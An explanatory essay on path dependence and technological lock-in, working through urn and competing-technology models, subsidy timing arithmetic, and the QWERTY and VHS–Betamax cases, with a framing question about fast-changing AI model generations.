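# Path dependence and lock-in in technology, and whether early intervention beats late correction

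## What path dependence and lock-in are, and what the timing question asks

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on its earlier events and not only on present conditions. Lock-in is a state that people are unlikely to leave, or can leave only at great expense or effort, even if another would be better. Economists, historians and political scientists use the two ideas to explain how a technology or a rule can stay in use after the reasons for choosing it are gone. More than half of the world's railway routes, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts, use a track gauge that began with horse-drawn coal carts. The same ideas lie behind the common advice that a small intervention early in a technology's development does more than a large one later.

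In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) restates the economist W. Brian Arthur's theoretical claim that a subsidy of a given size is more likely to change which technique wins if it arrives early than if it arrives late. The popular advice is a stronger claim because it compares a small early intervention with a large late one, and it holds only where the power to change the outcome falls steeply with time. The general theory does not specify how steeply it falls, so that has to be established with evidence from particular technologies.

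The timing question is pressing in artificial intelligence because developers replace their models within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later, on 17 November, according to the product-tracking site endoflife.date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists five versions of its Opus model from 2026 alone. Early action may matter little in such a field, since the next model can always correct the last one's faults, but it may matter a great deal if it changes something that later models inherit.

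### The terms

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which brought path dependence to wide attention, defined a sequence of economic changes as path dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on where it ends. His *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) gave a stricter definition in terms of probability. A process with an element of chance is ergodic if, in the very long run, the probability of finding it in each possible state does not depend on what happened on the way. When a deck of cards is shuffled enough times, for example, every order is equally likely, whichever order the deck started in. A path-dependent process is not ergodic, because its long-run probabilities depend on its own history. David's biological example is the formation of new species, which does not run backwards.

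Neither definition mentions waste or error. David also describes lock-in neutrally, as a system entering a region that it leaves only when an outside force or shock moves it or changes the relations among the people involved. The state it is locked into may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody regrets. British drivers keep to the left because all the others do, and they would gain nothing by switching to the right even if they could all do so for free.

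David also separates two things that Arthur's phrase "lock-in by small historical events" combines. An early event selects one of several stable states, but that state is stable because people's choices depend on one another. The distinction matters for timing because early intervention (an attempt to steer a technology before one option has a large lead) tries to influence the selection, while late correction (an attempt to change a technology after it is widely used and its effects are known) has to overcome the stability. David points out that the obstacles also differ. Early on, the people who need to coordinate may not exist yet, or may not have noticed that their interests are connected. Later, they exist and know their interests are connected, but they would all have to switch together.

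The literature uses the term "path dependence" loosely. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that the concept began as the idea that a small initial advantage or a few minor shocks could alter the course of history, and has since spread to almost any process in which someone finds increasing returns. Pierson distinguishes a broad meaning, in which earlier events simply affect later ones, from the narrow one he prefers, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely. An example he takes from the sociologist Andrew Abbott shows the difference. An organisation that has signed up 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it once had 100% than if it once had 10%. The organisation's history matters, even though nothing need be holding its membership at 40%.

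The advice to act early is sound only if a process has both path dependence and lock-in. With lock-in but no path dependence, every route leads to the same stable state, so an early push achieves nothing permanent. If the outcome depends on history but remains easy to leave, an early push does make a difference, but later events can undo it just as easily.

Lock-in usually affects a whole socio-technical system, not just a machine. Such a system is a technology together with the people, skills, firms, standards and rules that keep it in use. Typewriting in the 1890s, for example, consisted of the machines, the firms that made and bought them, the typists, and the schools that trained the typists. Nobody designed the whole system, and David considered this more important to the outcome than the engineering.

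A technology shows increasing returns to adoption when each additional user makes it cheaper, better or more useful for the next. Puffert separates supply-side gains from demand-side gains. On the supply side, producers learn from experience, so an aircraft maker needs far less labour to build its hundredth plane of a type than its first. On the demand side, there are network effects, which arise because users gain from using the same thing as others. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful to its owner each time another household installs one.

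Switching costs are the money, time and effort needed to move from one technology or rule to another, including the effort of coordinating those who must move together. A hospital that changes its patient-record system must buy software and retrain staff, and for months neighbouring clinics cannot read its files. Pierson identifies two marks of an increasing-returns process: switching costs grow over time, and it matters when something happens as well as what happens.

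### David's three conditions

David traced the survival of the QWERTY keyboard to technical interrelatedness, increasing returns and investment that is hard to reverse. People dispute whether QWERTY was a mistake, but these three conditions are useful either way, because each contributes to lock-in differently.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. An office benefited from a typewriter only if it could hire typists who had memorised its keyboard layout, and typists benefited from knowing a layout only if offices owned machines that used it. Interrelatedness blocks piecemeal change because a better version of one part won't work with the rest. It does not explain why one design should take over, since several incompatible systems could coexist in a market for decades.

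Increasing returns tend to produce a single winner. In David's account, each purchase of a particular keyboard made it a little more attractive for the next typist to learn that layout, which lowered the overall cost of the system built on it, so a small lead grew. Expectations could speed this up, because buyers who expect a design to win have a reason to choose it now, and their choices make it more likely to win.

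The switching cost comes from investment that is hard to reverse, a property David called "quasi-irreversibility". The investment can be in people's skills and habits as well as in equipment. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists had become expensive, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. This is perhaps the most useful detail in the article for anyone thinking about intervention, because it shows how the part of a system that is cheap to change gets adapted to the part that is expensive to change.

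According to Puffert, interrelatedness and increasing returns together make gradual change impractical and rapid change costly, because rapid change requires many parties to act at once, and irreversible investment adds to the cost for whoever switches.

All this differs from the mere durability of equipment. A factory may keep running an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it and a new one would cost more than the old one wastes. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, and it lasts only until the machine wears out and the owner buys a better one. But interrelated parts wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit the parts that remain, so a standard can persist long after all the original equipment has been scrapped.

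AI models are equipment with a very short service life. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release, along with the versions that customers have adapted to their own purposes. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises 60 days for its public releases. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but customers' requests to a retired model fail. The durability of the models alone can therefore cause very little lock-in. If AI has lasting lock-in, it must come from the data, habits, standards and rules that remain when a model is retired and that its replacements have to fit.

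### How developers train and replace a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large general collection. Midtraining continues with a smaller amount of selected, higher-quality data. Post-training uses demonstrations and rewards for success at tasks to turn the result into an assistant with particular behaviour. The developer then releases the model and starts on the next generation.

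The stages of training differ greatly in size. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on openly published models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and midtraining it on about 1.9 trillion. Post-training took 13.3 days. The boundaries between stages are partly conventional. "Midtraining" has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), and the K2 Team's midtraining data included examples of a model carrying out tasks, which were once typical of post-training.

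A new model generation does not always involve new pretraining. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (The Next Web) reported that the company had not trained a base model (the product of pretraining) entirely from scratch since GPT-4.5. This implies that GPT-5 and several later releases reused at least part of an older base model. Developers also replace their base models, but less often than the version numbers suggest. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses results that OpenAI published for the pretrained versions of 13 models since GPT-3.5.

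The timing question applies at two scales. Within one model, a developer can try to instil a trait during pretraining or leave it to post-training. Across generations, a developer or a government can try to settle something now or wait to learn from later models. The answer at one scale may not hold at the other, because a trait that survives all of post-training still disappears if the next generation starts from fresh pretraining on different data.

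### What "more effective" can mean

"Early intervention is more effective" can mean that the same effort changes the outcome more. This is leverage, and the theory of increasing returns favours acting early in this sense. "Early" here depends on how far one technology leads its rivals, and only indirectly on how much time has passed. Intervention may still be early for a forty-year-old technology with no dominant design, and already late for one that spread in a single year.

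Early intervention does not help if it pushes a technology in the wrong direction, and the people present at the start often cannot tell which of the technology's features will matter. David notes that neither the firms behind Betamax nor those behind VHS, the rival home-video formats, foresaw how important pre-recorded films and rental shops would become. According to Pierson, Arthur describes increasing-returns processes as inflexible late, which favours acting early, and unpredictable early, which makes it hard to know what to do. Writers on technology policy call this trade-off the Collingridge dilemma.

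The effect also has to last. A subsidy may end before the technology it supports has built up a lead, or later chance events may undo its effect, because they too can change the outcome while it is still open.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how early action can win on leverage and still lose overall. Let there be two options, one of them worth V more than the other. A push raises the chance that the favoured option wins by L, the intervener has picked the better option with probability p, and a share s of the effect survives. With probability p the push helps by L, and with probability 1 − p it does equal harm, so the expected gain is

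V × L × (2p − 1) × s.

Suppose an early push shifts the odds by 20 percentage points, but the intervener has only a p = 0.55 chance of being right. If the whole effect lasts, the expected gain is 0.02V. A late push that shifts the odds by only 5 points, from an intervener who is right nine times in ten, is worth 0.04V, twice as much. If its effect lasts, the early push matches the late one at p = 0.6 and is worth twice as much at p = 0.7. At p = 0.5 the expected gain is zero, however large the push. The formula leaves out the years that people spend with the worse option while they wait for a late correction, which can be a strong reason to move early on weaker evidence.

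David's policy advice avoids much of the problem of direction. He rejected the inference that governments should pick winners, and suggested that they could try to delay a market's commitment until more is known about where each path leads, and invest in finding out. This is also an early intervention and relies on early leverage, but governments need to know only that the market is committing too soon. David acknowledges the drawback that people who could have used the technology in the meantime have to wait. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the relevant knowledge arrives.

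## How small early events can decide the outcome: the basic models

The theory behind acting early comes from models simple enough to work out by hand. They show how fast the ability to change an outcome can fall, and this rate differs considerably between models.

### The Pólya urn

Economists use the Pólya urn as a simple model of increasing returns. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this without end. After the first draw, two of the three balls are the colour drawn, so that colour has a two-in-three chance of coming up next. Each ball stands for an adoption, which makes the next adoption of the same kind more likely.

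The red share fluctuates at first and then settles, because one more ball hardly changes the mix in an urn that already holds thousands. The share can settle at any value, so one run may end near 80% red and another near 37%. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely.

The average is much easier to predict. Suppose the urn holds r red balls among n. With probability r/n the next draw is red and the red share becomes (r + 1)/(n + 1). Otherwise it becomes r/(n + 1). Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives

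(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

The expected share after the next draw therefore equals the present share. Since this is true at every draw, the expected final share also equals the present share.

This determines exactly how large an intervention must be at different times to have the same effect. One extra red ball at the start makes the urn two-thirds red, which raises the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. When the urn has grown to 50 red balls among 100, one extra red ball raises the expected share by only half a percentage point. Reaching 2/3 now takes 50 extra red balls, which bring the urn to 100 red among 150. For an evenly split urn, the number of extra red balls needed is always half the number of balls already in it, so it grows in proportion to past adoptions.

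The single early ball produces the same average final red share as the 50 late ones, but it leaves the outcome much less certain. After the early ball, the final share can still take any value, and red ends up in the minority one time in four. After the 50 late balls, the final share lies between about 59% and 74% in 19 runs out of 20.

### Two kinds of adopter and a point of no return

In the urn model, one colour rarely takes the whole market. The standard model of how that can happen comes from Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper whose best-known version was published in 1989. It addresses a puzzle raised by the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who saw that when several firms' costs fall as they grow, one of them eventually prevails, but could not say which. Arthur approached the puzzle by following the market one customer at a time.

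Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each person keeps the old machine until it wears out, then adopts A or B and stays with it. There are two equally common kinds of people. R adopters have a natural preference for A and S adopters for B, and both kinds also gain from every earlier adoption of the technology they choose. Arthur wrote the payoffs as letters. With invented numbers they might be:

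| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 10 + 0.1 per past adoption of A | 8 + 0.1 per past adoption of B |
| S adopter | 8 + 0.1 per past adoption of A | 10 + 0.1 per past adoption of B |

At first, R adopters choose A and S adopters choose B. An S adopter chooses A instead when A's lead, worth 0.1 per adoption, outweighs the preference gap of 2, which happens when the lead exceeds 2/0.1 = 20 adoptions. Once A is 21 ahead, both types choose A, so its lead keeps growing and nobody picks B again. B wins in the same way if it gets 21 ahead.

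Between those two limits, the lead rises by one when an R adopter arrives and falls by one when an S adopter does, like a running score in a coin-tossing game. The order of arrival is the only thing an observer does not know. Arthur defines "historical small events" as events outside the observer's knowledge, so they need not be random in any deeper sense. The lead is certain to reach one of the limits eventually, and with these numbers it takes 441 adoptions on average (21 squared).

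The odds depend only on the current lead, so *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* can treat the process as a chain of possible leads that ends when either technology is 21 ahead. If A leads by d, its chance of winning is (21 + d)/42, which is 50% at the start and 74% when A is ten ahead. Preferences also affect the odds. If S adopters preferred B by 4 instead of 2, A would need a lead of 41 to win them over while B would still need only 21, and A's chance at the start would drop to about one in three.

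In this model, unlike in the urn, the effect of one extra adopter does not shrink as the market grows. An additional adopter of A raises A's chance of winning by 1/42, or 2.4 percentage points, whether that person comes first or four-hundredth, provided neither option is yet 21 ahead. After that, an extra adopter has no effect.

The order in which adopters arrive has a lasting effect on market shares only if there are increasing returns, meaning that payoffs rise with adoption. If past adoptions don't affect payoffs, the lead fluctuates at random but each option's share settles at half. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, which puts the leader's share at only 50.5%. If payoffs fall with adoption, as they do for hydroelectric power as the good dam sites run out, people turn away from whichever option is ahead, and the market again splits evenly.

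### What a subsidy costs early and late

The 1989 version of the model also has a simpler example with one kind of adopter, which the economists Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* in order to criticise it. Option A yields 10 plus 0.1 for each past adoption of A, and option B yields 4 plus 0.3 for each past adoption of B. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A, as does everyone after that. But B's payoff grows three times as fast per adoption, so the two options would yield the same after 30 adoptions each, and B would yield more at any higher equal number. If a hundred people all chose B, their payoffs would total 1,885, compared with 1,495 if they all chose A.

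A subsidy can get people to adopt B by paying each adopter the difference between A's payoff and B's until the two are equal. At the start, the first adopter needs 6, the second 5.7, and so on down to nothing after 20 adoptions, when B's payoff reaches 10. The payments form a triangle 6 high and 20 wide, so they add up to about 60. After 100 people have adopted A, though, A's payoff is 20. The first adopter of B now needs 16, the payments continue for more than 50 people, and the total is about 430, roughly seven times as much. The total cost is roughly the square of the payoff gap when the subsidy starts, divided by 0.6 (twice B's gain per adoption), so it rises faster than A's lead does.

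A subsidy that is too small has no lasting effect, even at the start. A budget of 50 would pay for the first 11 adopters of B. B's payoff would then be 7.3, still less than A's 10, so the twelfth person would choose A. Arthur saw the same difficulty for a government trying to keep a balance between road and rail, because a small subsidy fails to revive the option that has fallen behind and a large one drives out the other. The model therefore supports early action only above a minimum size, which casts doubt on the idea that a small nudge is enough.

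The late subsidy can still be well worth paying. Suppose another 1,000 people are due to adopt after the first 100 have taken A. They will earn about 70,000 in total if they all take A and about 154,000 if they all take B, so the switch gains about 84,000 for a subsidy of 430. The switch is worth making unless fewer than about 160 people remain, in which case too few would adopt B after it had improved enough to make up for its poor start. The sevenfold rise in cost is a reason to subsidise B early if the payer already knows that it will improve faster, but not a reason to reject a late subsidy.

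### What the models assume

Arthur listed the assumptions himself. People in his model cannot wait for a technology to improve, because their old machine has broken down. Their payoff depends only on past adoptions, so they have no reason to guess what others will do next. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody has an interest in promoting one. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute these assumptions, arguing that informed adopters could all choose B from the outset and that an owner of B could profit by subsidising its first users. Arthur expected foresight to make matters worse more often than better, because a widespread belief that one option will win can make it win, even if the belief rests on very little evidence.

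The models also assume that the gains from adoption never run out. In the example with R and S adopters, suppose each technology stops improving after its tenth adoption. Neither can gain more than 1 from its popularity, which is too little to overcome a preference of 2, so the two share the market permanently. If improvement stops after 30 adoptions, one technology can still take over, but only while its rival has fewer than ten adopters. Once both have ten, neither can gain a large enough advantage to take over. Arthur accepted that two technologies can coexist when learning is exhausted. This limit on improvement probably matters in practice, since few technologies keep improving at a constant rate however many people use them.

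Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, used simulations to test other assumptions. They gave each kind of adopter a preference gap of 0.6 and a gain of 0.01 per adoption, so lock-in required a lead of more than 60. All ten runs reached lock-in, though not always within the 10,000 adoptions they simulated. When they halved the gain per adoption, the required lead doubled to 120, and lock-in often did not occur within 10,000 adoptions. This follows from the coin-tossing arithmetic, in which doubling the required lead roughly quadruples the average wait.

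They then supposed that people cannot see a lead smaller than 5% of the market and follow their own preference when they see none. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. When 1,200 people have adopted, a lead must reach 60 to be visible, and the lead needed keeps growing after that. Chance produces a lead of 60 within the first 1,200 adoptions only about one time in six, and random leads shrink as a share of the market as it grows. The result was similar when people could see every lead but would abandon their preferred technology only for a gain of at least 5%. A little inattention or loyalty is therefore enough to keep both technologies in use in most runs. Lock-in also happens only early in the process, so early events mattered a great deal in the few markets that do tip.

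### How lock-in ends

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar used the same simulations to test ways of undoing a lock-in after A had taken two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 people. They first gave B a technical breakthrough that made it ten times as attractive intrinsically and A about ten times less so, but A stayed dominant every time. In a market of 3,000, a two-thirds share gives A a lead of 1,000 adoptions, which adds 10 to its attractiveness at 0.01 per adoption. Even after the breakthrough, B's greatest intrinsic advantage was only about 8. The lock-in did break when they enlarged the changes by another factor of ten. Whether a better rival can displace the leader therefore depends on whether its intrinsic advantage exceeds the advantage the leader gets from its accumulated lead.

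Removing the network effect worked more reliably. When S adopters no longer gained anything from others' choices, they went back to B, and the market tended to return to an even split. Weakening the effect for one group of users was not enough, even by a factor of a thousand. But in a variant where the gain from adoption depended on the technology rather than the user, B took over the market when A's gain was halved. The authors conclude that anyone trying to reverse a lock-in should work on the network effects rather than on a better product. One example would be a converter that let users of one format read the other, which would not require the rival format to match the leader's number of users.

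Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, express the general condition mathematically. They model two processes that each decay at rate a, linked by a coupling of strength D that feeds the larger at the expense of the smaller. The gap between them grows at rate 2D − a. If D is greater than a/2, any gap widens exponentially, so an early gap has grown many times larger by the time a later one appears. If D is less than a/2, every gap shrinks and how it began stops mattering. They argue that market and technology can lock each other in this way until a third force, such as political decision-making, disturbs them. Their argument shows what an outside intervention has to change, but they don't estimate how strong it must be in any actual market.

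Lock-in may also end without intervention. In Arthur's model, people choose once and never reconsider. Holehouse and Pollitt (2022), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, studied a model in which people can change their minds at any time. Each person is drawn both to the option that is better in itself and to the one the majority has chosen, and usually but not always chooses the option these influences favor overall. If people respond strongly enough to these influences, the group settles on one option, which may be the worse one. Because anyone may occasionally choose the other option, enough people will eventually do so together for the group to switch. The expected wait is finite, and it is shorter when the group has settled on the worse option.

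The wait to escape lock-in rises exponentially with the number of people. In one example, 50 people with a moderate pull toward the majority needed about 1,300 units of time to approach the long-run pattern, where a unit is roughly how long one person takes to reconsider. In another, also with 50 people but a much stronger pull, the spread of outcomes after ten billion units was indistinguishable from the spread after ten. When people in the model cared about everyone's payoff and not only their own, they followed the majority more closely and were more likely to stay stuck on the worse option.

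### Which parts of history matter

By David's stricter definition, the model of people who change their minds is not path dependent, because its long-run probabilities are the same from every starting point. The theorem behind this, which Page states, applies to any process that has a finite number of possible states, has fixed rules for moving between them, and can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Such a process has a single long-run pattern, which early events do not affect. A historian who claims that history matters in the long run therefore has to show that one of these conditions fails. Page allows that the long run may be too distant for the prediction to be useful, and the ten billion units above are an example.

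He also distinguishes history that affects the next event from history that affects the long-run outcome. In early Stuart England, local men took turns holding a parliamentary seat. Who held it next depended on who had held it last, but over the years each man held it about equally often. The same can happen with an urn if every red draw adds a blue ball and every blue draw adds a red one. Past draws affect each new draw, but the mix always returns to half and half. Evidence that one event influenced the next therefore doesn't show that the effect was permanent, and historical case studies often supply only that kind of evidence.

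Page also distinguishes processes by how much of the past an observer has to know. A process is state dependent if it has a fixed, finite number of states and the present one determines the odds of what comes next. It is path dependent, in his narrow sense, if the order of past events can also affect those odds. The Pólya urn falls between the two, because the number of possible mixtures keeps growing but the order of the draws is irrelevant. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1/20. The most famous model of path dependence is therefore not path dependent by this definition. Arthur's two-adopter model is state dependent while the market is open, since only the lead matters, and history decides its outcome because the process cannot leave either end state once it gets there. Someone who wants to intervene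 therefore needs to know only the present lead, not how it came about.

Page's earlier draft, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005), also separates processes that depend on their early path from those that depend on their recent path. For the recent kind, Page describes an urn from which each added ball is removed after a fixed number of rounds. A push at the start of such a process has no direct effect after that period, and a campaigner who wants a lasting result has to keep pushing.

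In his example of early path dependence, a push has the most effect just before lock-in. An urn holds one ball of each colour, and someone draws and replaces them until the same colour comes up three times in a row. They then remove the other ball, so every later draw gives the winning colour. Changing the first draw from blue to red raises red's chance of winning from 3/7 to 4/7, a gain of 14 percentage points. After one red, drawing a second red instead of a blue adds 29 points, and after two reds, drawing a third adds 57. The effect doubles with each step toward lock-in. Together with the urn where a push loses value from the first draw and the market where it holds its value until one option is 21 ahead, this example makes the advice to act as early as possible look too simple. In all three, a push does much less, or nothing, once the process has settled.

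Page shows that neither increasing returns nor dependence on history implies the other. To show that history can matter without increasing returns, he uses an urn with four colours in two pairs. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one, while green and brown are linked in the same way. Each draw makes its own colour less likely next time, which is the opposite of increasing returns. But the red-and-maroon pair grows just as one colour does in the Pólya urn, so its final share can be anything. Institutions that create a need for one another could lock a society in the same way, even if none of them gets better with use.

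To show the converse, he uses an urn in which both colours enjoy increasing returns but brown's are far stronger. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, while a brown draw adds a number of brown balls that grows with every round. Maroon may come up several times at first, and each time its chances improve a little. Sooner or later a brown ball comes up and the urn fills with brown. This happens in every run, so no early push for maroon can change the outcome.

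It can be hard to tell which kind of process a real market was. Page believes that the early car market was a brown-ball process. Petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient with use, but he writes that petrol's gains were so much larger that it would win if history ran a million times. Arthur used the same market to illustrate the opposite. He dates petrol's decisive edge to 1896–1898, when one or two designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day and large producers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. He also cites a 1970 NASA study that found a steam-driven car could weigh about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more to fuel. Neither argument is very strong. Page supports his with the remark that "you cannot carry electricity in a can", which counts against the electric car but not against steam, which also ran on fuel from a tank. Arthur's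 study shows what engineers thought feasible in 1970, which is weak evidence about what carmakers could have built in 1900. In effect, the two disagree about how quickly steam cars would have improved if they had kept their customers, and that rate is an input to the models, not a result of them.

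## When lock-in is a mistake that could have been corrected

Even if steam cars would have overtaken petrol ones with enough customers, carmakers in 1900 may have chosen sensibly given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis put this distinction between an inferior outcome and an avoidable mistake at the centre of the dispute over path dependence. They accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but doubt that markets often stay with an option that somebody could profitably have replaced.

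### The three degrees

Liebowitz and Margolis classify path-dependent outcomes by whether people lose from them and whether anyone could have avoided the loss. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. For example, someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life and be no worse off.

In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice because it turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, and changing it now would be costly. Liebowitz and Margolis don't call this inefficient, because people did as well as their knowledge allowed.

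In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse and the error is "remediable", a term from the economist Oliver Williamson. This means that people have, or once had, a feasible way to recognise and reach the better outcome but did not take it. To show that an error is remediable, a critic has to name a specific remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of administering it and of getting everyone to switch together. A better keyboard fails this test if adopting it would cost more than it would ever save.

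The third degree covers two situations because of the words "or once existed". In one, somebody knew at the outset which option was better, so early intervention could have prevented the error. In the other, people now know which option is better and would gain from switching even after paying for it, but each waits for the rest to switch, so the remedy is a late correction. The same error may be remediable at one date and not at another, because the cost of switching changes.

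Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure. They see nothing new in the other two, because economists have always allowed for durable equipment and for people who misjudge the future. They also think the third degree is rare, because anyone who spots an error that can be fixed can make money by fixing it.

### How an owner could prevent the error

Their mechanism works in the subsidy example from Arthur's model, where everyone picks A although B improves three times as fast. If a firm owns B and knows how fast it will improve, it can sell below cost at first, giving the first 20 customers discounts totalling 63 to make up for B's poor start. After that, B is worth more than A, which is still worth 10 because it has no users, and the firm can charge for the difference. It can collect up to 948 from the 21st through the 100th customers, about fifteen times what it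 spent. The firm doesn't need to be certain that B will improve, since a one-in-ten chance of earning 948 has an expected return of about 95, which is more than 63.

A's owner can also bid for customers. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract them and B's owner up to 2,090. They seem to have counted 110 adopters for B by mistake. The figure for 100 is 1,750, which is still enough for B's owner to outbid A's. They compare the owners to landowners in a new business district, who can offer the first firms low rents and recover the money once the district has become valuable. A patent gives the owner of a technology a similar incentive.

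The mechanism needs an owner who can recognise the better option, pay for the early losses and collect the later gains. Nobody owns a railway gauge in this sense. The other argument, that informed adopters could all choose B without an owner's help, has a weakness, because people who know the payoffs still don't know what others will do. If payoffs depend on how many people eventually join, nobody would have a reason to switch once everyone had chosen the same option, whether A or B. With 100 users of A, each gets about 20, while a lone user of B gets about 4.

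### QWERTY

Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) complained that the QWERTY story had reached newspapers, popular economics books and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In David's version, QWERTY's position was still weak in 1880, when the United States had only about 5,000 typewriters that used it. Rival makers soon offered other layouts. One of them, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters in its main row that could spell more than 70% of English words.

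David thinks touch typing decided the contest between keyboard layouts. It arrived in the late 1880s, and schools and manuals taught it first for QWERTY, which gave that layout a lead among typists and offices. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though newer mechanisms no longer needed it.

This is a claim about how QWERTY won, and it could be true whether or not QWERTY was a poor choice. The evidence that it was a poor choice came from comparison with the Dvorak keyboard, patented in the 1930s. David repeated a report that, in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If that were right, employers had ignored an almost immediate profit for decades. David also wrote that the market had standardised on "the wrong system". Liebowitz and Margolis read the two statements together as a third-degree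 claim.

The ten-day figure has not held up. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and argued that the trials in Dvorak's favour were unreliable. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that August Dvorak, who stood to earn licence fees, ran the Navy's 1944 study and wrote it up himself. They give more weight to a trial conducted for the US government and published in 1956. Earl Strong, who ran it, had no patent to promote, though he tested only 20 typists. The typists on Dvorak's layout were less accurate than those on the standard one, and Strong advised against switching.

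Estimates of Dvorak's advantage are now much smaller. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2 to 6% at most, while the usability expert Donald Norman, drawing on several studies, estimates about 10%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that retraining takes 100 paid hours and that a typist then types for four hours a day. A 2% gain in speed repays the cost in about 1,275 working days, or roughly five years. A 10% gain repays it in about 275 days, a little over one year. An employer might wait a year, but would lose the investment if the typist left. David made this point himself, noting that the wartime Navy, not an ordinary business, tried retraining.

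A beginner has no old habit to replace, so even a 2% gain might be worth having if Dvorak keyboards were widely available. Because they are scarce, QWERTY could persist even if it were slightly worse.

Puffert concludes that Liebowitz and Margolis appear to be right that switching from QWERTY would cost more than it gained, but finds modest support for David's claim that history left typists with a somewhat less efficient layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but they did not show that any did so in the years when QWERTY became the standard. They did show that typists on rival keyboards won well-known speed contests, which undermines popular accounts in which a single contest made QWERTY the standard. David, however, had given that contest a smaller role, as a demonstration that touch typing worked.

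Later research makes QWERTY's origin look much less accidental. In the early machines, the metal bars that carried the letters hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when a typist struck them in succession. The inventor, Christopher Latham Sholes, therefore kept common letter pairs apart. Galbraith and Kay report that typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have struck neighbouring bars in succession only 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. QWERTY was a good solution to a problem of the 1870s, but this doesn't explain why people kept using it after the problem was gone.

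Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY's survival is not path dependence either. They examined other layouts that would have avoided jams and found none that alternated better between the two hands, which generally makes typing faster. But this comparison covers only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples. They also argue that software now lets anyone rearrange a computer keyboard, yet hardly anyone moves the letters. This suggests that the gain from switching is small, but people who remap their keys still have to learn a new layout and use other people's keyboards. Sholes himself kept looking for improvements and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, filed a patent application for a different layout in 1889, a year before he died.

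The better layout may also depend on the device, and nobody in the 1890s could have allowed for phones with predictive typing. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) argues that QWERTY may suit these phones better than Dvorak, which puts all the vowels together.

QWERTY looks like a second-degree case at most. The Dvorak layout appeared about forty years after the industry had settled on QWERTY, so no one could have chosen it in time. The Ideal keyboard was available, but David cites no trial from the period showing that touch typists worked faster on it.

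### VHS and Betamax

The contest between home-video formats is a better test of Liebowitz and Margolis's mechanism, because firms owned both formats and spent heavily to promote them. Arthur had used it to illustrate increasing returns, since shops stocked more films for the format with more users, and buyers chose the format with more films. He added that if Betamax was technically better, as many people believed, the market had not chosen the best outcome.

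The history in Liebowitz and Margolis gives little support to that belief. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with a cassette that was small enough to carry easily and recorded for one hour. JVC's VHS used very similar technology but a larger cassette, which held more tape. Running a tape more slowly extends the recording time, with some loss of picture quality, so the larger cassette could always record for longer at the same quality, or at better quality for the same time. *Consumer Reports* compared the pictures in four reviews, and rated VHS better in two, Betamax better in one, and the two equal in the other.

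Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. The television maker RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, and in the summer of 1977 it began selling a four-hour VHS recorder for $1,000. Zenith, which sold recorders in Sony's Betamax format, cut its price to $996, but VHS was ahead within months. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. VHS had overcome Sony's early lead with a modest practical advantage, and there is little sign that buyers ended up with the worse format.

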